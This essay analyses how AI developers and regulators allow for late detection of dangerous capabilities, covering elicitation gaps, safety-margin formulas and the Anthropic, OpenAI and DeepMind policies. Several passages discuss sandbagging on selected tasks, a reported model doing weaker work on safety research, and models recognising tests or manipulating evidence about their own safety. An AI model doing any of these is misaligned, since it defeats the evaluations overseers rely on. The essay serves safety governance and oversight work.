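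The gap between the appearance of a precursor skill and that of the dangerous skill may be shorter than the interval between tests. If the precursor appears three months before the dangerous skill and tests are six months apart, there is only a 50% chance that a test falls within the gap. When one does, it leaves an average of six weeks to respond.

The two skills may also appear together because both depend on the same improvement. A better elicitation method could similarly make a model succeed at the easy and the dangerous task at once. Testing more often would not help in either case.

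The precursor may also never appear, because the model reaches the dangerous capability by another route. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) accepts that some skills have a predictable order. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. But researchers have no general method for establishing such an order or predicting the size of the gap between one skill and the next. They also lack a long record of successful forecasts, and may have few generations of models left in which to build one.

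Howe's work partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's criticism. The two-part mechanism explains why the previous-token head should come before induction, and the experiments measured the gap between them. Howe also uses the network's internal state, whereas Barnett and Thiergart criticise evaluations that rely on observed behaviour. But the work covers only one simple skill that researchers already understood, and the misleading language shows that a precursor can be necessary without being a reliable warning.

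Snell and colleagues' method tests the capability itself after fine-tuning, so it does not require identifying a separate precursor. If a model can succeed with an ordinary prompt, a suitably fine-tuned copy should succeed too, so fine-tuning should reveal the capability no later than prompting does, though possibly no earlier. On the four benchmarks, fine-tuning revealed it earlier, but the gap in compute varied more than twofold between tasks, and nobody can predict how large it will be for a new capability.

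Fine-tuning also requires examples of success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may have none if a model discovers a kind of attack that people have not thought of. A forecast based on known attacks could then be accurate about those attacks but miss the new one.

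## How developers and regulators allow for late detection

Decisions about safeguards depend on the most a model could do, but a test score gives only a lower bound. Developers and regulators allow for this gap in three ways. They set the capability level that triggers action below the dangerous level. They require new tests after a set increase in computing power or after a set number of months. They also add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

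### When testing can set an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when a test can support a claim about the most a model could do. A developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden back doors a model inserts into company code each month. They then build a similar task, get the model to perform as well as possible on it, and use the result to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

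For misuse by people, the limit holds only if the testers are at least as good at eliciting the capability as the people who might misuse it. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, are more skilled and can read the same published research. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer can repeat the test with it and respond to the result, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers.

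A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but not one whose weights it has released, because other people can keep improving their copies. Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers could substitute for the entire machine learning research community. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have to forecast how far later methods could improve the model. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that it may discover new capabilities only after deployment and have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model.

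Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also weakens the limit. Training a helpful-only model will probably remove a general aversion to dangerous tasks, because the aversion will show up during that training. It may not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tasks. Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks can fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. A model that sandbags only when asked to collude with other models will still fail the collusion task if it was one of the five used for testing.

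Human demonstrations can also teach a model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Redwood Research accepts some remaining underperformance if a safety margin allows for it. Its essay judged that models of its time were probably not capable of selective sandbagging. That is harder to assume now that GPT-6 Astra has done weaker work on tasks described as safety research.

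### How wide a margin has to be

A margin has to cover whatever the test misses, the progress models make before the next test, and the progress they make while the developer prepares safeguards. Suppose a model's true time horizon is *G* times the measured one, tests are τ months apart, safeguards take σ months to prepare, and horizons double every *D* months. The dangerous level must then be at least

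*m* = *G* · 2^((τ + σ)/*D*)

times the level that triggers action.

In AISI's hacking tests, one model's time horizon was six times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million, so *G* is at least 6 for a developer who uses the smaller budget. The table assumes that an eight-hour horizon is dangerous, safeguards take two months and horizons double every four months. It also assumes, optimistically, that the larger budget reveals the model's full time horizon.

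| Token budget | Months between tests | Margin needed | Measured horizon that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 6 | 24 times | 20 minutes |
| 2.5 million | 1 | 10 times | 48 minutes |
| 50 million | 6 | 4 times | 2 hours |
| 50 million | 1 | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours |

In this example, raising the token budget narrows the margin more than monthly testing does. But this advantage would disappear if the larger budget slowed testing so much that the developer could run only one test every 17 months.

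Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a safety margin of a factor of six in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. It also called for new tests after every fourfold increase. The effective compute of a model that narrowly missed the action level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for anything the first test had missed. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

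Even without an allowance for the next test, a fivefold elicitation gain would reduce the margin from 6 to 1.2. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods do not improve, the remaining margin equals about six weeks of progress. A twentyfold gain would be more than three times the original margin. The policy reduced this danger by setting aside 1% of compute for elicitation, which was enough for most of the fine-tuning in Davidson's survey but could not cover methods that had not yet been invented.

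In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These early-warning tests were meant to leave a buffer before models reached the dangerous level. Because effective compute can grow sixfold between tests, the buffer has to cover more than a sixfold increase, even if the tests miss nothing.

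### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed numbers

Anthropic removed the sixfold margin and the 1% elicitation budget in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that new research can make such specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the right margin. The revised policy instead required elicitation to match the effort expected of potential attackers, and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

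The same revision lengthened the interval at which Anthropic reassesses improvements made after initial training from three months to six, because frequent tests left its teams too little time to improve their methods. If horizons double every four months, the extra three months multiply the necessary margin by 1.7. The change therefore narrows the margin only if the better methods reduce *G* by more than 40%.

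Anthropic rewrote the policy again as version 3.0 in February 2026. The current text, from July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If employees start using an internal model just after that date, the next report could come about seven months later.

Anthropic has to publish sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start with that determination, any delay in recognising the greater risk also delays publication.

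A warning also leads to less automatic action than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The company argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold if it cannot make a strong safety case and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

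In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays criticism of this change, including Nathan Calvin's objection that the new policy abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Without that commitment, Anthropic may get an early warning from a wide margin and still not pause.

The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

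### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Late detection of a Critical capability can therefore leave part of development without the required safeguards, even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research area for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

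In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI faced a more serious decision in August with GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

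OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI based that judgment on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It isolated the model's testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its agentic work for risky actions. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

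The precaution put stronger controls in place 25 days before confirmation. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether these controls prevented an incident. Apart from the paused work, the main known drawback is the computing power needed for the new monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts this overhead at about 20%.

Even this precaution depended on a test result, so if Astra gained the capability before the August evaluations, it went for some time without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires during development. One confirmed case also cannot show how often precautionary designations are mistaken, particularly since OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence either way.

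OpenAI has since added safety reviews at fixed stages of a model's development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before wider release. During research, OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their environments. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

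### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic allows a forecast to trigger one of its thresholds. Its policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. For example, if compute and training methods had each improved threefold over some period, the combined gain would be ninefold, and twice that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in the same period.

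Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces Anthropic's changing assessment through its stock-market filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

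Benchmarks can show faster progress only after researchers have built the improved models, so the evidence arrives late. Acting on a forecast avoids some of that delay, but outsiders have a harder time checking a forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. According to Zinner, Anthropic also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

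Models may have crossed the threshold months earlier without anyone noticing. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came at least 118 days late. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

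This dispute also shows that a numerical threshold can't settle much when the measurement is uncertain. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, while METR's estimate of the later acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Waiting before internal use

A company can also delay using a new model. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period after training before it may use a new model to speed up further development, and that it has postponed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027.

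Two weeks may be enough for a measurement like METR's, but not for writing a new set of long tasks if the existing ones prove too easy. InfoCity reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations, along with independent safety audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement.

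Existing laws are less demanding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they consider catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. The act does not specify a test that a model must pass before employees use it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

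The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary but more specific about tests. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, reduce the risk of sandbagging and match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve. They also agree to include a safety margin for poor elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the code does not set the margin's size. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and California's act.

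In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Unlike a periodic report, such a review can happen before employees rely on the model.

### The cost of acting early

A wide margin restricts models that are not yet dangerous. In the example above, a developer who uses the small token budget and tests every six months has to act at a measured horizon of 20 minutes. If the test missed no capability, the model is about 18 months of progress away from the dangerous level. Users may lose access for that long because the developer allowed for an elicitation gap that did not exist.

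That loss can include security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Because attackers could use the same skill, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers. This preserves some of the benefit, but other defenders have to wait.

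*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, argues that misuse of hosted models is a relatively small danger because people will probably notice small incidents before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is a reasonable case for narrower safety margins on hosted models. It does not apply to released weights, and withdrawing a model offers little protection when the first serious incident could be catastrophic.

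Companies may also weaken or disregard thresholds that trigger too early. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive independently. In 2024, the company decided that this level did not justify those safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further tests instead. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour it even then, because a commitment that companies drop whenever it is inconvenient offers little assurance.

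Smaller responses at lower thresholds could reduce this pressure. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. A developer could test more often and monitor internal use at the first threshold, and restrict customers only at a higher one. A false alarm at the lower threshold would then take up some computing power and staff time, but most users would keep their access.
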